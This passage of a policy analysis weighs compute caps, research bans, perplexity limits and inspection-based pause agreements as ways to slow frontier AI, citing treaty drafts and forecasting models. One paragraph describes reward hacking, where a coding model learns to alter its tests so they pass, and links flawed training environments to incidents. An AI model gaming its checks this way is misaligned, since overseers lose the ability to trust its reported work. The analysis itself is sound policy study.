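Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the training runs in the original research paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Nine needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

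A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a limit of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that frontier developers use by the tens of thousands. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These caps would be very strict, limiting a research team's total compute over a period, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month. A cap on each training run would block even fewer innovations, because the total compute for one research paper often covers many runs.

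The estimate of one half could still be too high or too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and many leave out the larger tests that show whether a method still works in a big model. The catalogue also omits post-training and the innovations that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic made and used in their closed models. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, so losing a major new design would count the same as losing a minor adjustment.

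Algorithmic research has become more compute-intensive. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the total speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, even though developers trained frontier models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times as much. But part of the growth probably reflects what researchers had available rather than what they needed.

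### Methods that pay off in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the benefit of a new method depends on the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, then fitted a scaling law to each design.

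The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 showed no such pattern. Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them from a modern transformer and found almost the same scaling exponent. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains over the LSTM multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold.

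For a run of about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

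These results rest on a long extrapolation from tiny models. The LSTM's exponent strongly affects the totals, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality or reinforcement learning. The trend within the experiments is better evidence than the 3,360-fold total.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached similar conclusions with small models of two sizes. Methods they expected to help at any scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. They conclude that restricting hardware may slow progress but will not stop it entirely.

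A cap would also leave progress from better data largely intact. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well. They also think research on model design contributed mainly by making more compute usable, for example by keeping huge runs stable. Under a cap, work on data selection would keep its value, but work on making more compute usable would lose much of its value.

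### Finding a method and profiting from it

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to develop a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the method helps once developers use it. These can differ greatly, as they do for the transformer. Barnett's finding that half the innovations could still be developed under a strict compute cap therefore need not conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' warning that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

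| Method | Compute used to develop it | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips of the time | Increasingly, in larger runs |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips | Negligible FLOP, but hardware as fast as 50 H100s | On large clusters |
| RMSNorm, which stabilises training | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | At any scale, but less than twofold |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on hardware as fast as 2.5 H100s | At any scale |

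By Barnett's estimates, the transformer's inventors used hardware about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s, so even the strict hardware cap would have let them invent it. But the cap would have stopped anyone from training a model large enough to get most of the transformer's benefit. It would also have ruled out ZeRO, though nobody limited to eight chips would have had much use for it.

Before a newly found method brings any benefit, someone has to recognise that it is worth scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may seem to help only modestly, or even to do harm, in small tests. In an essay for Epoch AI, a member of Sanderson's team goes further and says that the largest advances historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The claim about development is hard to reconcile with the transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge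 that researchers often first find scale-dependent methods in small experiments.

A cap would make it harder, but not necessarily impossible, to recognize an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes of the scaling curves. Researchers who know what to look for can do the same under a cap, though they would be less sure that the trend continued in a model thousands of times larger.

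This makes the hidden loss smaller than the first objection suggests, at least for a cap on individual training runs. Most small experiments would continue. The main loss would be the large run that shows whether a promising trend in small experiments holds at scale, plus the benefits if it does. A single licensed run above the cap could provide much of the missing information.

### When compute stops growing

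A hardware cap is a different matter, because it limits experiments as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models of what happens when compute stops growing. With K for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, the models are

K = A · T and K = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms always help in the first model, but in the second, an extreme version of scale-dependence, they help only until A reaches T. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. If A then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 100,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second, where only more compute can raise it further.

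The truth probably lies between the two models. The second model also assumes that the direction of research would stay the same, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt. Researchers may have found so many methods for large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as many university researchers already do.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the supply of new methods instead. They assume that

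dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments, k is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of efficiency.

If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is tripling each year when the freeze begins. Efficiency then grows 2.1-fold in the first year, compared with 3-fold if compute had kept growing, and 6.5-fold over five years, compared with 243-fold.

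Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time people need to do them. They relied on OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend implied. Reaching 80% reliability would take seven years longer than the trend implied. These dates are less useful now because progress has sped up since 2019–2025, the period they fitted. Their experiments also covered only two families of models, and task length increased slightly less with compute at the highest compute levels.

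The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, gives similar results. In spring 2026, one of its developers used it to estimate when AI would fully automate coding if both training and experimental compute stopped growing.

| Compute growth stops | Full coding automation | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
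| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

In this model, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, and growth in experimental compute accounts for about 70% of growth in research effort. A freeze has no immediate effect on research because researchers keep the chips they have and miss only those that would have arrived later. Over the 12 years after an early freeze, methods improve at about half the usual speed. Growth in training compute, which normally supplies roughly half of AI progress, stops, so AI advances at about a quarter of the usual pace.

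In the model, a freeze starting in 2029 delays full coding automation by only about a year, because little progress remains by then and researchers already have far more chips. The delay depends on how near automation is when the freeze begins, so if AI has advanced faster than the model assumed in the spring, the delay from a 2027 freeze would be closer to the 2029 figure. The parameters come partly from interviews and surveys, and no one has tested the model against a real freeze.

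Both forecasts could fail if AI itself takes over much of the research. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute, not labour, is the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as compute and human researchers, only if each extra point on Epoch's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the recent figure at about 9%, based on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they think is probably too high. But they think the figure has been rising, so a hardware cap may become easier to overcome.

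Scale-dependent methods make such an acceleration less likely, but perhaps only slightly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company's methods become about three times as efficient in a year while its training runs triple in size. At the old size, the new methods are still 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over similarly short periods, so growth in compute inflates their figures only a little. This matters little for a one-year forecast, but over a ten-year cap, small differences would compound, and researchers might run out of methods that work without more compute.

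### Whether a cap redirects research

The second objection holds only if the cap makes researchers work harder on algorithms, or work on different ones. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic has raised this worry about limits on pretraining loss, warning that labs could spend the time looking for better ways to train models. Barnett also accepts that scarcity might make researchers more creative, and that strong caps could shift research towards methods that need less compute.

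DeepSeek, which had to work around American restrictions on chip exports, is the usual example of algorithmic progress under a compute limit. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. One of its main techniques was also mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, which Sanderson and colleagues class as scale-dependent, with its largest benefits in runs above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's success therefore shows how much a company can do with fewer chips, but it is weak evidence about research under a very low cap.

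A cap on training runs would free some chips for experiments, though probably not enough to matter much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the company moved all of that to experiments, it would have 11% more experimental compute. That would raise research effort by about 4%, according to the AI Futures Model's estimate.

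Shifting researchers to work on efficiency could make a larger difference than shifting chips, but developers already have strong reasons to look for efficient methods. With or without a cap, a more efficient method lets them train a better model on the chips they own. In a plateau they have even more reason to put their best researchers on new methods, because they gain so little from larger runs. Most of the shift would then happen even without a cap.

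A cap far below the plateau, however, would stop developers from training models as large as those they already sell, so any method that restored the lost capability would be very valuable. The second objection is therefore strongest against strict caps on individual runs that leave plenty of chips for experiments, like the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty. The treaty's critics can fairly say that the ceiling would have to fall over time. Its supporters can reply that a falling ceiling, combined with limits on hardware, makes each further gain harder to find and to use.

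Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers the reverse policy, limiting research while compute keeps growing. It treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that this would be ineffective, since existing methods would become more powerful as training runs grew.

### Overhang

Even if a limit holds, an overhang may make progress jump when the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the size of the jump depends partly on whether AI then catches up with its old trend or only resumes its old rate of growth.

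Some people once argued for developing AI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. If the most capable AI always needed most of the world's chips, they reasoned, no single breakthrough could suddenly lead to thousands of copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls racing for this reason suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment.

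Developers under a limit can accumulate unused training methods as well as chips. Larsen and colleagues made this point in December 2026 about OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity. Developers could keep finding better pretraining methods but could not use them to push a model's loss below the agreed level. Someone might leak or steal the unused methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once.

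A compute cap creates a different overhang. Developers can use more efficient methods immediately if each run stays under the cap, so fewer methods go unused. The overhang is mostly unused compute, plus any extra benefit that scale-dependent methods would bring in larger runs. If chips allow a run 16 times larger when a two-year cap ends, an ordinary method gains 16-fold in effective compute. The method described earlier, with an exponent of 0.06, gains as much as the old method would from 28 times more compute.

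Neither jump matters much while the plateau lasts. The danger is that someone finds a way to make large runs productive again before the cap ends. Developers would then have both the method and the chips as soon as it ended.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that governments or companies might never release the whole overhang, because a limit can stay in place or be lifted gradually. They would still prefer to restrict the build-up of unused methods as well as compute.

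Their reply is convincing when the danger is close. Suppose capability starts at 100 and normally rises by 10 points a year. A limit holds it at 100 for two years, after which it rises by 50 points a year until it is back on trend. If models become dangerous at 110, the limit delays the danger from the end of year one to about two years and two months. If they become dangerous at 130, the danger arrives after three years with or without the limit. Researchers would have two years to study the weaker models, but only six months, instead of two and a half years, to study everything between 100 and 125. If progress resumed at 10 points a year instead, the same limit would delay the danger by two years at either threshold.

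Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's own long-term plan. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build computing capacity. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would be without the extra compute. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. Because companies would also have to publish new algorithms, including those the agreement banned, a defector could use them immediately.

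Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. That would leave fewer unused chips, and governments could add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying a large stock of valuable ones. But new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, so Forethought suggests favouring scale-dependent methods, which a secret project with little compute would gain little from stealing.

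## Limits on training compute when progress comes from elsewhere

Developers who get little from larger pretraining runs can still improve AI by doing more post-training, letting models reason for longer, building better tools for agents or looking for new designs. They have already made this shift once. According to Epoch AI, the speed-up in capabilities that began in April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for most of the following two years. A cap on pretraining compute imposed in spring 2024 would probably not have prevented most of that progress.

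### What a cap on training runs covers

| Source of progress | Does a cap on training runs cover it? | What governments would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Only if the cap counts all training | Total compute over a model's whole history |
| Inference compute | No | What chips are running, and for how long |
| Agent tools | No | What the complete system can do |
| New designs | Only if they need large runs | Capability, or the research itself |

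Suppose a law caps pretraining at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that reaches the cap can still do as much reinforcement learning as it likes. If the law instead caps total training compute, a developer that used 7 × 10²³ FLOP on pretraining has 3 × 10²³ left for all other training. The regulator then has to keep a running total for each model, even when one company builds on another company's model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempted answers, and the developer then adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts takes much of the compute but involves the same calculations as serving customers, so the law has to state that it counts as training.

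More inference compute can make a model more capable without further training. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if it first reasons for a million tokens. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses as much compute as five million of those long answers. Barnett points out that if reaching dangerous abilities this way takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But the inspectors would need to know which models the chips were running, and perhaps for what purpose.

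Agent tools are mostly ordinary software that lets a model search files, run programs, keep notes and divide a job among several copies of itself. A model that passed a safety test in January might fail it in June with the same parameters, because better tools let it do more. A regulator would therefore have to test the whole system and repeat the test when the tools changed.

New designs make the threshold unreliable, because regulators would have chosen it from experience with transformers. If a new design needed only a hundredth of the compute for the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

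Legal compute thresholds already miss some frontier models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

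backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, trailing developers with unmonitored chips may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The worry also depends on the size of the cluster. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 500 years for 10²⁶ FLOP, while 8,000 would need about a year. The disclosure is therefore bad news for agreements that monitor only the very largest data centres, and much less so for agreements that monitor nearly all of them.

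### A draft treaty that also restricts research

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council and bring in as many other states as possible. The halt could last for decades and would end once the dangers had passed, which might require a field of alignment research with years of proven success.

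The draft sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring starting at 10²² FLOP. Both thresholds apply to "total training FLOP", which seems to include post-training. The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using those models but couldn't train new ones that large. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

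To enforce the ceiling, states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory, which is easier because the supply chain is concentrated. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow for a training run at the ceiling. In larger facilities, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell training from inference. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later allow fewer inspections and more kinds of use.

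The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. It exempts AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. States would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a list, in permitted medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

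Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets AI improve through the other. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train will take 1/81 as much in four years. The 16-chip cluster could then train it in about three weeks instead of five years, and eventually home computers would be enough. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, and they warn that the next such jump might come with little notice. A method unrelated to today's neural networks might need far less compute still.

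The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models are safe. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well once a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development. The safety assumption seemed easier to defend in November 2025 than it does now, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. If that automation becomes substantial, the treaty's reasoning would require controls on inference, which are more invasive. Scher and colleagues also name reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may become less important, but they think their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon.

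### How a threshold wears away

Barnett's *The Closing Window* considers what could make the same regime unworkable. A training threshold protects people only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms make both conditions less likely to hold.

Governments can respond by lowering the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. To keep capability constant, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²², where the draft treaty's monitoring begins, in a little over four years at the slowest rate and less than 14 months at the fastest. Each reduction restricts more harmless work, first at smaller companies and then at universities. If one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, controlling compute would no longer be feasible.

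Barnett rates how reversible each loss of control would be.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips or new production; training distributed over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
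| Reversible | Loss of trust in chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are judgments, and some of the boundaries are debatable, but the top row has a clear basis because everything in it is knowledge or software, which people can copy. A government can recover chips or change its policy on inspectors, but it can't take back a training method that researchers have already learned.

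A plateau in the returns to larger training runs does not stop any of the developments in the top row. It could speed up the first two if developers moved their best researchers to algorithms and inference. If governments waited for a plateau to reduce the downsides of a cap, a cap of the same size might therefore control much less.

Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, and acknowledges that they would be hard to verify. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research, and then cannot prove that it has no secret programme even if it has none. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems did the research, because a few people with a capable model could replace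 a large team. Governments would then need to monitor inference to enforce the restrictions.

Scher and colleagues are optimistic in hoping that a research ban would do negligible damage outside AI, even if it had to be fairly broad within the field. Jerry Kaplan objects to a ban on superintelligence that nobody can tell which research leads to it, and this objection is much stronger against a research ban than against a compute cap. A list of approved methods avoids part of the problem, because an inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list. But a hospital with a better way to train a diagnostic model might then have to wait for the coalition's approval, and the coalition would have good reason to refuse methods that also improved general models.

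### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

Governments or developers could instead limit a measured result, whatever compute and methods produced it. Pachocki regards pretraining as teaching a model to compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, and thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through better compression. The common limits he proposed in November 2026 would therefore apply to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, among other measurements. Developers could go past a limit after reaching a milestone, such as building a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees quickly explained that Pachocki's idea was not yet a specific proposal.

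Unlike a compute cap, a limit on log-perplexity automatically accounts for better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches a log-perplexity of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a compute cap has to fall tenfold to keep blocking such models, while a log-perplexity limit of 0.70 can stay the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute because a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also track loss during a run and stop before they reach the limit.

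Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Companies' figures are hard to compare. A level of perplexity does not correspond to a particular danger that evaluators could test for. The measure ignores progress outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, which makes it hard to choose a limit. OpenAI's latest internal model has a loss of 0.732. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, lowering the loss to 0.70 removes almost a quarter of the loss that could still be removed, but if it is 0.2, the same step removes only 6%.

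Kaplan objects mainly to the neglect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 both have a loss of about 0.90 but score 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal reports that o1 has almost the same loss and scores between them, at 142.5. A limit set at a loss just below 0.90 would have allowed all three. Loss does not reflect longer reasoning either, because longer reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's post.

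These figures are evidence against the idea that new abilities come mainly from compression, but they don't refute it. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.141 and the index score rose by another 27 points. OpenAI could have improved its post-training over the same period, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that rise came from better pretraining.

Kaplan also expects developers to respond to a limit on pretraining, perhaps by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that a program usually scores. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model rewarded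 whenever its tests pass might learn to alter the tests. Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence from the company that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

This objection is strongest when pretraining is improving quickly, as it is now, because a limit then gives developers a reason to look for a substitute. In a plateau, they would already be moving to reinforcement learning, so the limit would add little to the danger. It would also prevent little, since pretraining loss would hardly fall even without the limit.

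Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would still help, though less than other ways of slowing AI. They reply that progress outside pretraining is a reason to add further limits, because it shows the proposal is incomplete. But they also think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

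Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's worry that developers could manipulate the measure. Technical auditors would have to examine training methods and data, and might need to do some training themselves to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. Even then, manipulation could be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change to the training objective that worsens the score as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant cheating, and would let a third party judge the results on a shared set of text. They would favour the standard much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused pretraining methods, the overhang discussed earlier.

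Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought that limiting the capability of trained models was a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, and wanted to limit AI research and development itself. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agreed that any rule covering only pretraining would not be enough.

Limits on overall capability, which Kaplan would track alongside loss, would cover post-training and, if evaluators tested the complete system, tools and long reasoning too. However, evaluators would have to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A compute total is a poor guide to danger, and a capability score comes closer to what people fear, but a developer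 knows the compute total before training and gets the score only afterward. Kaplan would place outside auditors inside companies to verify measurements on models that the public cannot use.

### What a wider limit costs

After a plateau, a cap on training runs sacrifices fewer benefits but also does less to slow AI progress, because progress no longer depends much on the large runs it forbids. Governments can make the limit more effective by extending it to research or inference, but they then give up benefits that the plateau did not reduce.

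In the earlier low-value example, the plateau kept the cost of a two-year training cap down to $6 billion a year, but it does not lower the cost of restricting research or inference. Suppose that post-training, better methods and new tools would add $80 billion a year over the same period, and a research ban prevents three-quarters of that gain. The cap and the ban together cost $66 billion a year, eleven times as much as the cap alone. If governments also restrict inference as tightly as the earlier hardware cap did, they give up another $200 billion a year from wider use of existing models.

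The wider limit may still be justified, because it also prevents more harm. If the progress that the research ban stops would have caused $110 billion of expected harm a year, the combined cap and ban have a net benefit of $44 billion a year before enforcement costs. If the expected harm is only $40 billion a year, they have a net loss of $26 billion. Supporters of a research ban therefore have to argue that AI progress is dangerous, and cannot rely on the claim that larger runs are nearly worthless.

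Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these harms because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Readers who think the danger is much lower will find the treaty hard to justify, whether or not scaling has stalled.

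Some proposals fall between a training cap and a general research ban. Faisal describes one from Amodei, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Larsen and colleagues discuss another, under which companies would shift compute away from capabilities research. Both slow the process by which better models speed up research, and neither requires governments to interview thousands of academics or restrict the models customers already use. They would still delay useful methods, and the delay would grow as AI does a larger share of the research.

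## Whether low returns make rival states readier to agree

Premise 4 of the economic argument is that parties accept limits more readily the less they lose by doing so. For rival states, part of the potential loss comes from the risk that the other side cheats. A plateau lowers that risk, because a state would gain little from a secret training programme. But it also makes larger models less dangerous, so both sides gain less from agreeing not to build them. Whether premise 4 holds for states depends on which effect is larger.

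### What a pause has to offer each side

In Gan's model of a pause, a leading country and a follower agree to stop improving AI while they continue safety research. Each can comply or secretly keep improving its AI. The payoffs below are invented and have no natural unit.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

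Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. If both paused, each would gain 1.5, with 0.9 coming from a lower chance of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved on development.

Inspections make a pause possible. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheater ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. A pause can hold when, for each country,

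ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

Here C is a country's payoff when both pause, R its payoff when both race, and T its payoff from an unanswered breakout. The response window w is the number of months in which the other country can still find and answer a breakout, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, measured in expected findings per month. The right side is the most monitoring that a country will pay for.

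With Gan's numbers and a window of 12 months, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month, and each country will pay for up to 0.056, so the pause can start. It may still fail to, because racing remains an equilibrium, since a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

The standard of deterrence here is low. At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme within 12 months. That is enough to make cheating no better than compliance on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what either country will pay for. A pause would therefore be much harder to accept than it is in the model for governments that fear the worst case more than the average one.

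### Why the response window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is copying methods the leader has already found. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower relies more on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that has halted.

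Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. It needs 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. With these payoffs, the countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

The last workable date depends heavily on the price of monitoring because that price sets the shortest workable window. At double the price, the countries need 13.8 months, which is more than they have even on the first day. At half the price, they need only 3.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a breakout to succeed. The date also depends on how quickly governments act. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme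 after a finding, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Gan's assumption that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself is debatable. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it restarts with far more research capacity. If reaching that level first is all that matters, the follower has no reason to cheat. The model therefore fits best if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a military crisis.

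### Less temptation and less danger

Gan holds the payoffs and the cost of monitoring fixed throughout the pause. The payoffs depend on three kinds of input that a plateau could change. Controlling the most advanced AI is worth 4 units to a country, on top of 1 unit for surviving. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2.

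The first row below is Gan's example. The other rows are derivations that use the same formulas and follower catch-up times but change the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Gain from cooperating | Shortest workable window | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Control of AI is worth a quarter less | 1.35 | 4.6 months | About month 30 |
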